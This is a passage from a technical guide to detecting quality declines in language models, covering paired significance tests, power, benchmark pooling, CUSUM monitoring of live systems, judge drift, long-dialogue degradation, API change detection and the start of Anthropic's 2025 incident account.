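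In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared this variation with the effects of compression. They gave 2,400 questions to two models that choose from fixed options. Restarting a server with identical settings changed 0 to 22 answers, and changing the serving software or the batch size changed 6 to 16. Compression to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 answers, and compression to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. The mildest compression was therefore hard to distinguish from a restart. An evaluator can measure this background variation by running the baseline twice.

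### Counting losses and gains

Suppose a baseline and its successor answer the same 1,000 questions, and accuracy falls from 80.0% to 78.5%. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a on n questions, or about 1.3 points for each version. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.26² + 1.30²), or about 1.8 points, and chance alone would produce a fall of at least 1.5 points about one time in five.

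This calculation wastes information, because both versions answered the same questions. An unusually easy set would raise both scores and leave the difference much the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question. For this, the evaluator needs to know which questions each version got right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
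|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 760 | b = 40 |
| Baseline wrong | c = 25 | 175 |

The difference comes entirely from the 65 questions, out of 1,000 (n), on which the two versions had different results, with 40 losses (b) and 25 gains (c). The paired standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or about 0.8 points, which is less than half the unpaired standard error.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results of this kind in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to detect declines in language models. If the versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the 65 flips behave like 65 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

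p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. The probability of 40 or more heads in 65 tosses is about 0.04, so the fall is significant at the 5% level. The unpaired comparison of the same answers gave a p-value of about 0.20.

This one-sided test detects only declines. Testing for a change in either direction would double the p-value to about 0.08, which is not significant. The evaluator has to choose between the two tests before seeing the results, because choosing the one-sided test after seeing a decline would double the rate of false alarms.

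The exact test is also slightly too cautious. With 65 flips, significance requires at least 40 losses, so false alarms occur about 4% of the time instead of 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In the example, the mid-p value is about 0.03.

### How many questions a small decline requires

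Power is the probability that a test will detect a real decline of a given size. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the power of McNemar's test depends on the number of questions, the size of the decline and how often the two versions get the same result. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues give a formula equivalent to

power ≈ Φ(δ√(n/r) − 1.645)

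where δ is the true decline, r is the share of questions that flip, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 questions and a flip rate of 6.5%, the test would detect a true decline of 1.5 points only about 59% of the time. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed for 80% power, a common minimum.

| True decline | 5% of questions flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
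| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 0.5 points | 12,400 | 24,700 | 49,500 |
| 0.3 points | 34,300 | 68,700 | 137,400 |

Halving the decline quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. More flips also make a decline of a given size harder to detect. With 90 losses and 75 gains, accuracy would still fall by 1.5 points, but the p-value would be about 0.14. Miller does a similar calculation for a 3-point difference and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

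When answers vary between runs, the evaluator can also ask each question several times and average the scores. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Lowering the temperature would also reduce variation between runs, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior being measured.

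Repeated answers to one question should not be counted as separate questions. If the evaluator ran the example four times with identical results and counted 4,000 questions, there would be 160 losses and 100 gains, and the p-value would fall from 0.04 to about 0.0001 without any new information. Treating related questions, such as several about one passage, as independent is a milder form of the same error. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

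### The test on real models

Kübler and colleagues tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions. They began with four changes that should do no harm: rerunning the model, using different serving software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped, but accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points and the test detected no decline. When they reran the model, all but three of the 331 flips were on mathematics problems, probably because those require long written solutions.

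They then tested compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and the 70-billion-parameter (70B) Llama-3.3. One form of compression leaves the model intact but stores its cache, the working memory of the conversation, in 8 bits. The last three columns of the table give p-values from three ways of combining the benchmarks.

| Version | Change in accuracy | Flips | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
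|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point model | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, only the parameters in 8 bits | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, compressed cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.000017 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 70B, compressed cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The decline in the 8B model with the compressed cache is almost certainly real, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. The evidence for the 0.3-point decline in the 70B model (p = 0.025) is much weaker, because the team tested 13 compressed or pruned versions and one of them could easily produce a p-value that low by chance. A real decline is still plausible, since the same setting clearly harmed the smaller model. With the 20,282 questions used for the 70B model, the test would miss a true decline of this size about a third of the time.

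The method can also expose faults in the serving software. A 4-bit version of the 70B model lost 39 points, but the drop was much smaller when the team spot-checked it with different software. They concluded that the original software probably had a bug.

### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. It works best when a decline affects every benchmark, but large benchmarks can drown out a decline in a small one.
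- The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the highest value. A computer then replaces every flip with a coin toss and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulations whose highest value is at least as large as the real one. This test works best when a decline affects only one benchmark.
- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. It compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Two p-values of 0.10 combine to about 0.056. In simulations, this method performed reasonably well for both kinds of decline.

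Whether benchmarks are pooled or tested separately can change the result, as it did for the 8B model with only its parameters in 8 bits. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model had 17 losses and 4 gains, which gives a p-value of 0.004 for that benchmark alone. The pooled test detected no decline because the model had more gains than losses on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that is much larger than GPQA.

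The team raises an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In theory this rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. An evaluator who wants to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% can choose one test in advance or require a p-value below 1.7% from at least one of the three.

Evaluators can save money by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions captured 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression and 89% of those caused by the compressed cache. But the trimmed set no longer measures overall accuracy. It could also miss a fault that erased some of what the model knew most reliably, because it leaves out the questions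 that the baseline always answered correctly.

### Whether flips are damage in themselves

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy hides the damage from compression because losses and gains cancel out. In their main comparison of compressed models, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong.

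They explain the balance by how close in probability the model's top two options are. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, which can change the answer when those options are nearly tied, and near-ties are more common when the model is wrong. On MMLU, one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which offset many of the losses.

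To show that flips matter, the team tested free-form writing on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. The same 4-bit version scored 7.02, compared with 7.43 for the original. But one compressed version of the smaller Llama 2 13B scored 0.35 points higher than its original, and the team attributed such gains to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain much of the 0.41-point fall. All six compressed versions of the 70B model scored below the original, which is stronger evidence of a decline, although all six were compared with a single score for the original.

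Kübler and colleagues reply that harmless changes also cause flips, and that a fall of less than 2 points can be a real decline. In their tests, the 8-bit floating-point model caused flips on 8.7% of questions and the compressed cache on 9.0%, but only the cache lowered accuracy. An alarm set at 5% flips would have gone off for both and missed the decline in the 70B model.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, make a similar case with a simple identity. If g is the share of flips that are gains, then

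new accuracy = old accuracy + r(2g − 1)

The flip rate r limits how far accuracy can move, and g determines whether it rises or falls. The team also studied KL divergence, which measures how much a compressed model's word probabilities differ from the original's. Across 28 versions of one Qwen model, those with larger divergence tended to have lower benchmark scores (correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. This is less surprising given that the team set the group's boundary where the correlation stopped being significant.

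Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips only a warning of damage that may or may not be visible in other tasks. Kübler and colleagues have the better argument about how to detect a fall in accuracy. But flips that cancel out in the accuracy score can still hurt users who depend on particular answers. When Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed the larger of their models to 4 bits, its accuracy changed by a net six questions out of 31,275, but 436 individual answers got worse.

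Such cancellation is common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analyzed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but 128 of those still contained flips. An evaluator who has the paired results can report losses and gains separately, overall and by subject, without running more tests.

### Scores between right and wrong

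McNemar's test needs answers that are either right or wrong. For other scores, Kübler and colleagues use a paired permutation test:

1. For each question, subtract one version's score from the other's so that a positive difference means the new version did worse.
2. Calculate the average difference.
3. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus, and calculate the average again. If the versions are interchangeable, either sign is equally likely.
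4. Repeat the third step m times, for example 10,000, and count the k averages at least as large as the real one.
5. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

On simulated right-or-wrong scores, the permutation test gave almost the same p-values as McNemar's test. It is more sensitive when scores have intermediate values. In one experiment, TruthfulQA answers were scored by word overlap with reference answers. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.2%, and the original 59.2%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014, which rose to 0.047 when every score was first converted to pass or fail.

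The same test works for the other metrics, provided the evaluator chooses the right unit:

- Claim precision: the unit is the whole response, because claims in one response tend to be right or wrong together. The evaluator compares the two versions' precision on each prompt and decides beforehand how to score responses without claims.
- Logical consistency: the unit is the family of related questions, scored for example as 1 if the answers contradict each other and 0 if they don't. With only two possible scores, McNemar's test also works.
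- Brier score: the unit is the question, and the score is the squared error of the confidence. If both versions are right but confidence falls from 90% to 60%, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.16. McNemar's test would ignore this question because it did not flip.

The test needs a small change for expected calibration error (ECE) because ECE is not an average of scores for single questions. For each question, the evaluator randomly decides whether to swap the two versions' confidences and grades, then recalculates both ECEs from the full set of questions. The evaluator repeats this many times and compares the resulting differences in ECE with the difference between the actual versions.

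### What a p-value leaves open

A p-value does not measure whether a decline is large enough to matter. With enough questions, even a loss of 0.1 points will produce a tiny p-value. On 100 questions, a 5-point fall in accuracy from 10 losses and 5 gains gives a p-value of 0.15, which is not significant. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible sizes for the decline. In the example with 1,000 questions, the 90% interval runs from a decline of 0.2 points to one of 2.8, so the true loss could be trivial or serious.

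Failing to find a decline does not show that two versions are equally good. To support a claim that they are, Singh recommends stating the largest acceptable difference in advance and checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated such a margin.

This check can require many questions. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that a typical comparison needs 2,164 questions on MMLU, where 14% of results flip, and 749 on GPQA, where about 5% do. These figures are too low for the 80% power Singh intends, because the formula allows for a chance error in only one direction. With that many questions, even two equally good versions would pass only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions on MMLU and 1,000 on GPQA.

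Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If an evaluator checks 20 subjects separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. Comparing several models has the same effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models require 15 comparisons. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With 20 subjects, each p-value would have to be below 0.25%, which makes small declines harder to detect. Repeating a test every day also makes false alarms more likely and requires its own rules for when to raise an alarm.

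A low p-value also does not show what caused the decline. If the new version ran on different serving software, that software may be responsible. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore compared each compressed model with an uncompressed one running on the same software.

Finally, the result applies only to the kinds of question in the test. If a model got much worse at summarizing contracts in Spanish, a test of English trivia would not reveal it, however many questions it included. Some faults in deployed models went unnoticed in evaluations partly for this reason.

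## Watching a running system for decline

An operator who knows when a model changed can run both versions on the same questions and compare them once. But a fault in a running system can start on any day, so the operator has to keep measuring. Repeating an ordinary significance test soon produces false alarms.

*Who Drifted* found this problem in a common monitoring method, which compares recent scores with the baseline after every new observation. The method raised false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, it raised the alarm before the change.

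### Detection delay and false alarms

Waiting for stronger evidence before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real declines. Operators can therefore describe an alarm rule by its average time until a false alarm when quality is stable and its average delay in detecting a real decline.

Suppose an operator grades 200 fresh questions a day and the model's normal accuracy is 80%. The standard error of a daily score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. Now suppose a fault lowers accuracy to 77%. On average, an alarm that goes off when a daily score drops below about 75.3% catches the decline in three or four days, but it also goes off falsely every 20 days. Lowering the limit to 72.2% reduces false alarms to about one in 335 days but increases the average delay to nearly three weeks.

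### The CUSUM rule

Both limits treat each day separately and ignore the evidence from earlier days. The statistician E. S. Page published a rule in 1954 that adds this evidence up, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Let xₜ be the score on day t, μ the baseline accuracy and σ the standard error of a daily score. The version for detecting declines is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ)/σ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

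The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The rule subtracts the allowance k from each day's shortfall, which pulls the sum back toward zero while accuracy is normal. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of good days doesn't offset a later decline.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the decline the operator most wants to catch. For a decline of one standard error, that is 0.5 standard errors, often used with a threshold of 4. In the example, the rule subtracts 1.4 points from each day's shortfall and raises the alarm when the remainders add up to more than 11.3 points. The table shows a possible run in which accuracy falls to 77% on day 3.

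| Day | Score | Standard errors below 80% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.5% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 77.5% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 75.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 76.5% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 78.0% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 75.0% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 78.5% | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 76.0% | 1.4 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single score comes near the 72.2% limit, but the sum crosses its threshold on the eighth day of the decline, which is a typical delay. For these settings, a table from the statistics software company SAS lists an average of 335 days to a false alarm and 8.4 days to detect a decline of exactly one standard error. The decline in the example is slightly larger, at 1.06 standard errors, and an approximation in Bourazas's lecture gives 7.6 days. The operator therefore needs about eight days and 1,600 graded questions to detect this decline.

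The next table converts other entries in the SAS table to this example, with the allowance still at 0.5.

| Threshold | Days to a false alarm | Delay for a 1.4-point decline | 2.8 points | 5.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17 days | 6.4 days | 2.7 days |
| 4 | 335 | 27 days | 8.4 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 931 | 38 days | 10.4 days | 4.0 days |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51 days | 12.4 days | 4.7 days |

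Raising the threshold by 1 nearly triples the time between false alarms but delays the detection of a 2.8-point decline by only two days. Small declines remain slow to detect at any setting. With an average of 335 days between false alarms, an operator has about a two-in-three chance of getting one within a year. An operator who monitors ten subjects separately would get one about every 34 days.

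CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* instead uses a rule based on betting. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets that scores have fallen, at odds that are fair if they haven't. The alarm goes off when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 units. If scores never decline, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. But the bettor may lose money during a long normal period and then has to win it back before the alarm can go off.

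The same reasoning applies within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a trained form of CUSUM to find the point where a model starts hallucinating. In the cases it caught, this detector raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate.

### Baselines and probe questions

These delays apply only if the operator knows the baseline exactly. If normal accuracy is really 79% but the rule uses 80%, the average time to a false alarm is 47 days by Bourazas's approximation, instead of about 335. Measuring a baseline to within a percentage point takes thousands of questions, because even with 2,000 the standard error is 0.9 points.

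The calculation also assumes that each day's chance errors are independent. In live traffic they often aren't, because a news event or a large customer's project can make questions harder for a week. In Bourazas's example, half of each deviation carries over to the next observation, and a rule designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

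Asking the same probe questions every day removes much of the noise. When Kübler and colleagues tested compressed models, rerunning an unchanged model flipped 1.3% of its answers. At that rate, scores from two runs on the same 200 questions would typically differ by about 0.8 points, compared with 4 points for two fresh sets.

But a fixed set may contain few of the questions that a fault affects. Suppose accuracy on all questions falls by 3 points and 9% of answers change between right and wrong. The score on 200 fixed questions then has about a one-in-ten chance of staying the same or rising. Repeating the same questions every day won't correct this, but fresh questions will eventually reveal the decline. Using both fixed and fresh questions gives the operator a fast signal and a slower but more complete one.

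Probes also have to cover each kind of task. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as hosted by competing companies. One company's copy of Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as the others on knowledge questions but was severely degraded on multi-step reasoning. The study also repeated its measurements after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest provider that was reliable and close to the best in accuracy changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases in the first interval and 2 of 18 in the second. The main causes were outages, usage limits and companies leaving the market, but quality sometimes fell without notice.

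### When users ask different questions

Accuracy on live traffic can also fall because users start asking harder questions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changing prompts, users and document collections among the reasons for continued monitoring. It also states that the textbook assumption of one fixed distribution of observations before a change and another after it may not hold.

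If overall accuracy fell only because users are asking harder questions, accuracy measured separately on easy and hard questions will stay the same. This test works only if the operator's categories capture what made the questions harder. Stable scores on a fixed set of test questions also suggest that the traffic changed rather than the model, but they don't prove it, because a fault may affect only the kinds of request that users have begun to send. The most direct check is to run the baseline version of the model on recent questions, but providers often retire old versions.

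### When the judge is unreliable

Operators who use an LLM judge to score live traffic may mistake an update to the judge for a decline in the system. *Who Drifted* tests a remedy. People rate 200 responses before monitoring begins, and the current judge regrades one of these for every five new responses. A fault in the monitored system can't affect the old responses, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. If this gap triggers an alarm before the main monitor does, or up to 300 responses afterward, the method attributes the change to the judge.

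One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Most average scores rose, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more lenient judge can hide a real decline in quality, though it doesn't cause a false alarm about one. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 responses.

In another test, stricter grading instructions lowered most scores, as a decline in the system would. The rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in all 120 on summaries. The method works much less well when the judge is checked less often. In a simulated change, with 50 human-rated responses and one regrading for every 20 new responses, the main monitor usually went off first, and the rule then wrongly identified the system as the cause in at least 80% of the runs.

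A judge can also become less reliable without any update. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that agreed with people on last month's conversations may disagree with them on this month's. Retesting the judge on the old human-rated responses can't reveal this, because neither the responses nor the judge has changed. The operator needs new human ratings of recent traffic.

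In experiments with German and English shopping conversations, Kleinkop and colleagues used such ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions repeatedly. This restored agreement after they shifted the mix of conversations. But their system received a human rating for each response without delay, and real feedback is scarcer, slower and less consistent. Each rewrite also changes the judge, so the operator has to regrade the saved baseline responses. Probes with known answers don't depend on the judge, and He and colleagues recommend them as a safeguard against biased evaluators.

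### A decline inside long conversations

Some declines happen in every long conversation, even when the model, the users and the judge stay the same. In a November 2026 study, Şenol examined whether label-free metrics could warn of such a decline before accuracy fell. The dialogues ran for 100 turns and covered budgets, inventories, laboratory procedures and project schedules. The user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked about the current state. A program computed the exact answer at every turn.

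Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 dialogues each, after adjusting the difficulty to each model. In one condition, the model received the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. In the other, it received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

With the full conversation, all three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. With the summary, accuracy averaged 65% to 71% over turns 21 to 100. The drop also occurred in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't explain it. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full conversation and 82% to 86% with the summary.

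The label-free metrics barely changed during the collapse. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini, the only model for which Şenol had complete data on repeated answers.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Start of the dialogue | End of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Logical coherence (no contradictions between steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
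| Similarity of repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Agreement fell mostly after accuracy had collapsed, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. Similarity rose overall, so an operator watching it would have seen an apparent improvement. Şenol attributes this to the model settling on a wrong state. If the model records 30 crates in a warehouse that contains 40, it can calculate every later total correctly from the wrong number and give the same wrong answer each time.

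### Looking for an early warning

Şenol counted a metric as an early warning only if its alarm came before the accuracy alarm, its false-alarm rate stayed under control, and both held across models. No metric met this standard.

The alarm rules needed at least 20 turns to establish a baseline. With the full conversation, accuracy had collapsed by then, so the degraded replies became the baseline. An operator could instead take the baseline from the early turns of many conversations, or from conversations that use a state summary, provided the questions are equally difficult.

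To test the rules without this problem, Şenol used the dialogues with summaries and made the questions harder at scheduled points. He developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM rule for accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama and 1 of 18 in Gemma within 33 turns. A rule for coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also did so in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues whose difficulty never changed.

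The monitor's design was part of the problem because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. Şenol later removed this restriction by measuring each score against the first 30 turns. The accuracy rule then detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes, depending on the model, but the coherence rule detected only 5 to 8. When both rules raised an alarm in the same dialogue, the coherence alarm typically came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm for Llama and 10 turns after it for Gemma.

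The study tested only three models, all far weaker than the best current ones. Even the hardest planned questions were too easy for a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B. The tasks involved arithmetic and record keeping, not open conversation. Şenol did not test semantic entropy or the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities, either of which might have done better. The summary also shortened the input, removed old replies and supplied the correct state all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these preserved accuracy. The results show that accuracy can collapse while consistency and agreement look healthy, but not how often this happens to current models in ordinary use.

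### Pooling conversations

Even with every answer graded, one conversation contains too little evidence to reveal a small decline. Şenol derived the smallest drop that a simple test can reliably detect. The test takes the average accuracy over the last 20 turns of m conversations and has a 5% false-alarm rate. To detect a drop δ at least 80% of the time, it needs

δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√(20m)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with eighteen. These figures apply to a single check. Controlling false alarms over all the checks from turn 34 to turn 100 raises them to 38, 15 and 9 points.

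Simulations of the actual alarm rules gave similar results. With one conversation, the rules could detect only drops of about 0.5, which is larger than the experiment's scheduled changes of 0.1 to 0.3. Pooling six conversations made drops of 0.2 detectable, and pooling eighteen did the same for drops of 0.1.

On the real data, a CUSUM rule applied to groups of six dialogues detected every type of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two groups without a change to test for false alarms, and the rule raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's. Even zero false alarms in two groups would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

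Pooling helps only if the conversations share the decline and the metric responds to it. Similarity of replies rose as accuracy fell, so combining more conversations can't make it a better measure of quality. Pooling can also hide a decline that affects only some conversations. When *Who Drifted* simulated a mild decline in one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even with an expensive judge grading 30% of responses, but monitoring each topic separately did. Operators therefore have to pool conversations of the same kind and allow for the extra false alarms that come with more monitors.

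### Asking again without the conversation history

A model stuck on a wrong state may give a different answer if it sees the question without its own earlier replies. An operator could ask some questions with and without those replies and track how often the answers differ. This needs no reference answers and only one extra reply per question.

Şenol's other experiment gives some support for this idea. He revealed each of 48 mathematics problems in four to nine pieces and compared models that saw the whole conversation with models that saw only the user's messages. Keeping the model's replies lowered final accuracy from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's accuracy fell from 96% to 85%, which could have been chance. Across the three models, there were 39 cases where only one condition produced the right answer, and in 34 of them it was the condition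 without the earlier replies.

So when the two answers differ, the one given without the earlier replies may deserve more trust. But the experiment didn't test whether such disagreements appear early enough to warn of a decline. Şenol tested a related signal, whether the model was ready to answer without its earlier replies but asked for more information when they were included. This signal detected problems that had already appeared but didn't predict them. He suggests comparing the answers themselves next.

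The method would also miss errors that occur with both the full and the shortened history. In a long record-keeping task, the model would still have to combine dozens of updates if only its own replies were removed, and it would lack the facts if the user's messages were removed too. A separate, verified record of the state solves this problem, and Şenol recommends keeping one anyway because it prevents most of the decline.

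### Detecting change instead of decline

Some monitors check only whether a service still behaves like the same model, which takes much less computation than grading its answers for quality.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hosted models the single letter "x" once an hour and recorded the log probabilities of each model's most likely first tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the team compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the previous 24. They flagged a change only when the difference was large both in absolute terms and compared with the service's usual variation.

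The team followed 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to be especially stable. None of the providers the team contacted confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

To measure accuracy under controlled conditions, the team made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them further, pruning them or adding noise. They compared their method with a test on sampled text and a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. AUROC measures how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones. Costs are for one sample per hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

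| Method | AUROC | Cost per year | Smallest share of parameters whose removal it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Sampled text from 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

The difference in cost is more impressive than the difference in AUROC, since the confidence intervals for log probabilities and the algebra questions overlap widely. The main obstacle is access, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. A method that uses only one token could also miss changes that affect only later parts of a response, such as a setting that makes replies shorter.

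Tests on sampled text work with almost any service but need more requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a hosted model with a trusted copy on the tester's own computer:

1. The hosted model answers each of 100 prompts once, and the local copy answers each one 100 times.
2. The local copy scores how surprising the words in each response are.
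3. For each prompt, the tester ranks the hosted response among the 100 local ones.
4. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. A statistical test checks whether they do.

The method often detected 4-bit but not 8-bit compression of Gemma and Mistral models. The two methods it was compared with did not detect 8-bit compression either. The method requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

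Detecting a change doesn't show that quality fell. One rival method flagged a hosted Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the method flagged the model in 21% of trials. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected was probably just as superficial, because the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

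Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested services hosting DeepSeek V4 Flash for both changed outputs and lower accuracy. They asked each service to choose digits at random, 50 times for each of 12 prompts, and compared the frequencies with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own service. The 600 requests cost about a third of a cent per service. All six outside services differed clearly from DeepSeek's own. However, all seven services, including DeepSeek's, scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on 198 graduate-level science questions, a range that chance could explain. The sample was too small to rule out a decline of a few points.

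The size of a change was no better a guide to quality. On 89 programming and computer tasks, DeepSeek's service succeeded 54% of the time. The service that differed most from it in the digit test succeeded 51% of the time, while one of the two that differed least succeeded only 37%. Most of that service's failures were timeouts, which may have had nothing to do with the model's answers.

A change alarm is therefore most useful as a trigger for a graded comparison. Since the old version may no longer be available by then, the operator has to save its answers to a set of test questions in advance. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because quality can fall without any change to the model. In Şenol's dialogues, the same model's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% within 20 turns, and a monitor that sent it the letter "x" every hour would not have detected the decline.

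## Cases in which deployed models got worse

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which Claude's answers got worse, the first in August and September 2025 and the second in March and April 2026. Each period involved three separate faults. User complaints, not routine evaluations, prompted both investigations and led to most of the findings.

### Misrouted requests, stray characters and a compiler fault

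The first fault of 2025 began on August 5, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. This made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the coding agent misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

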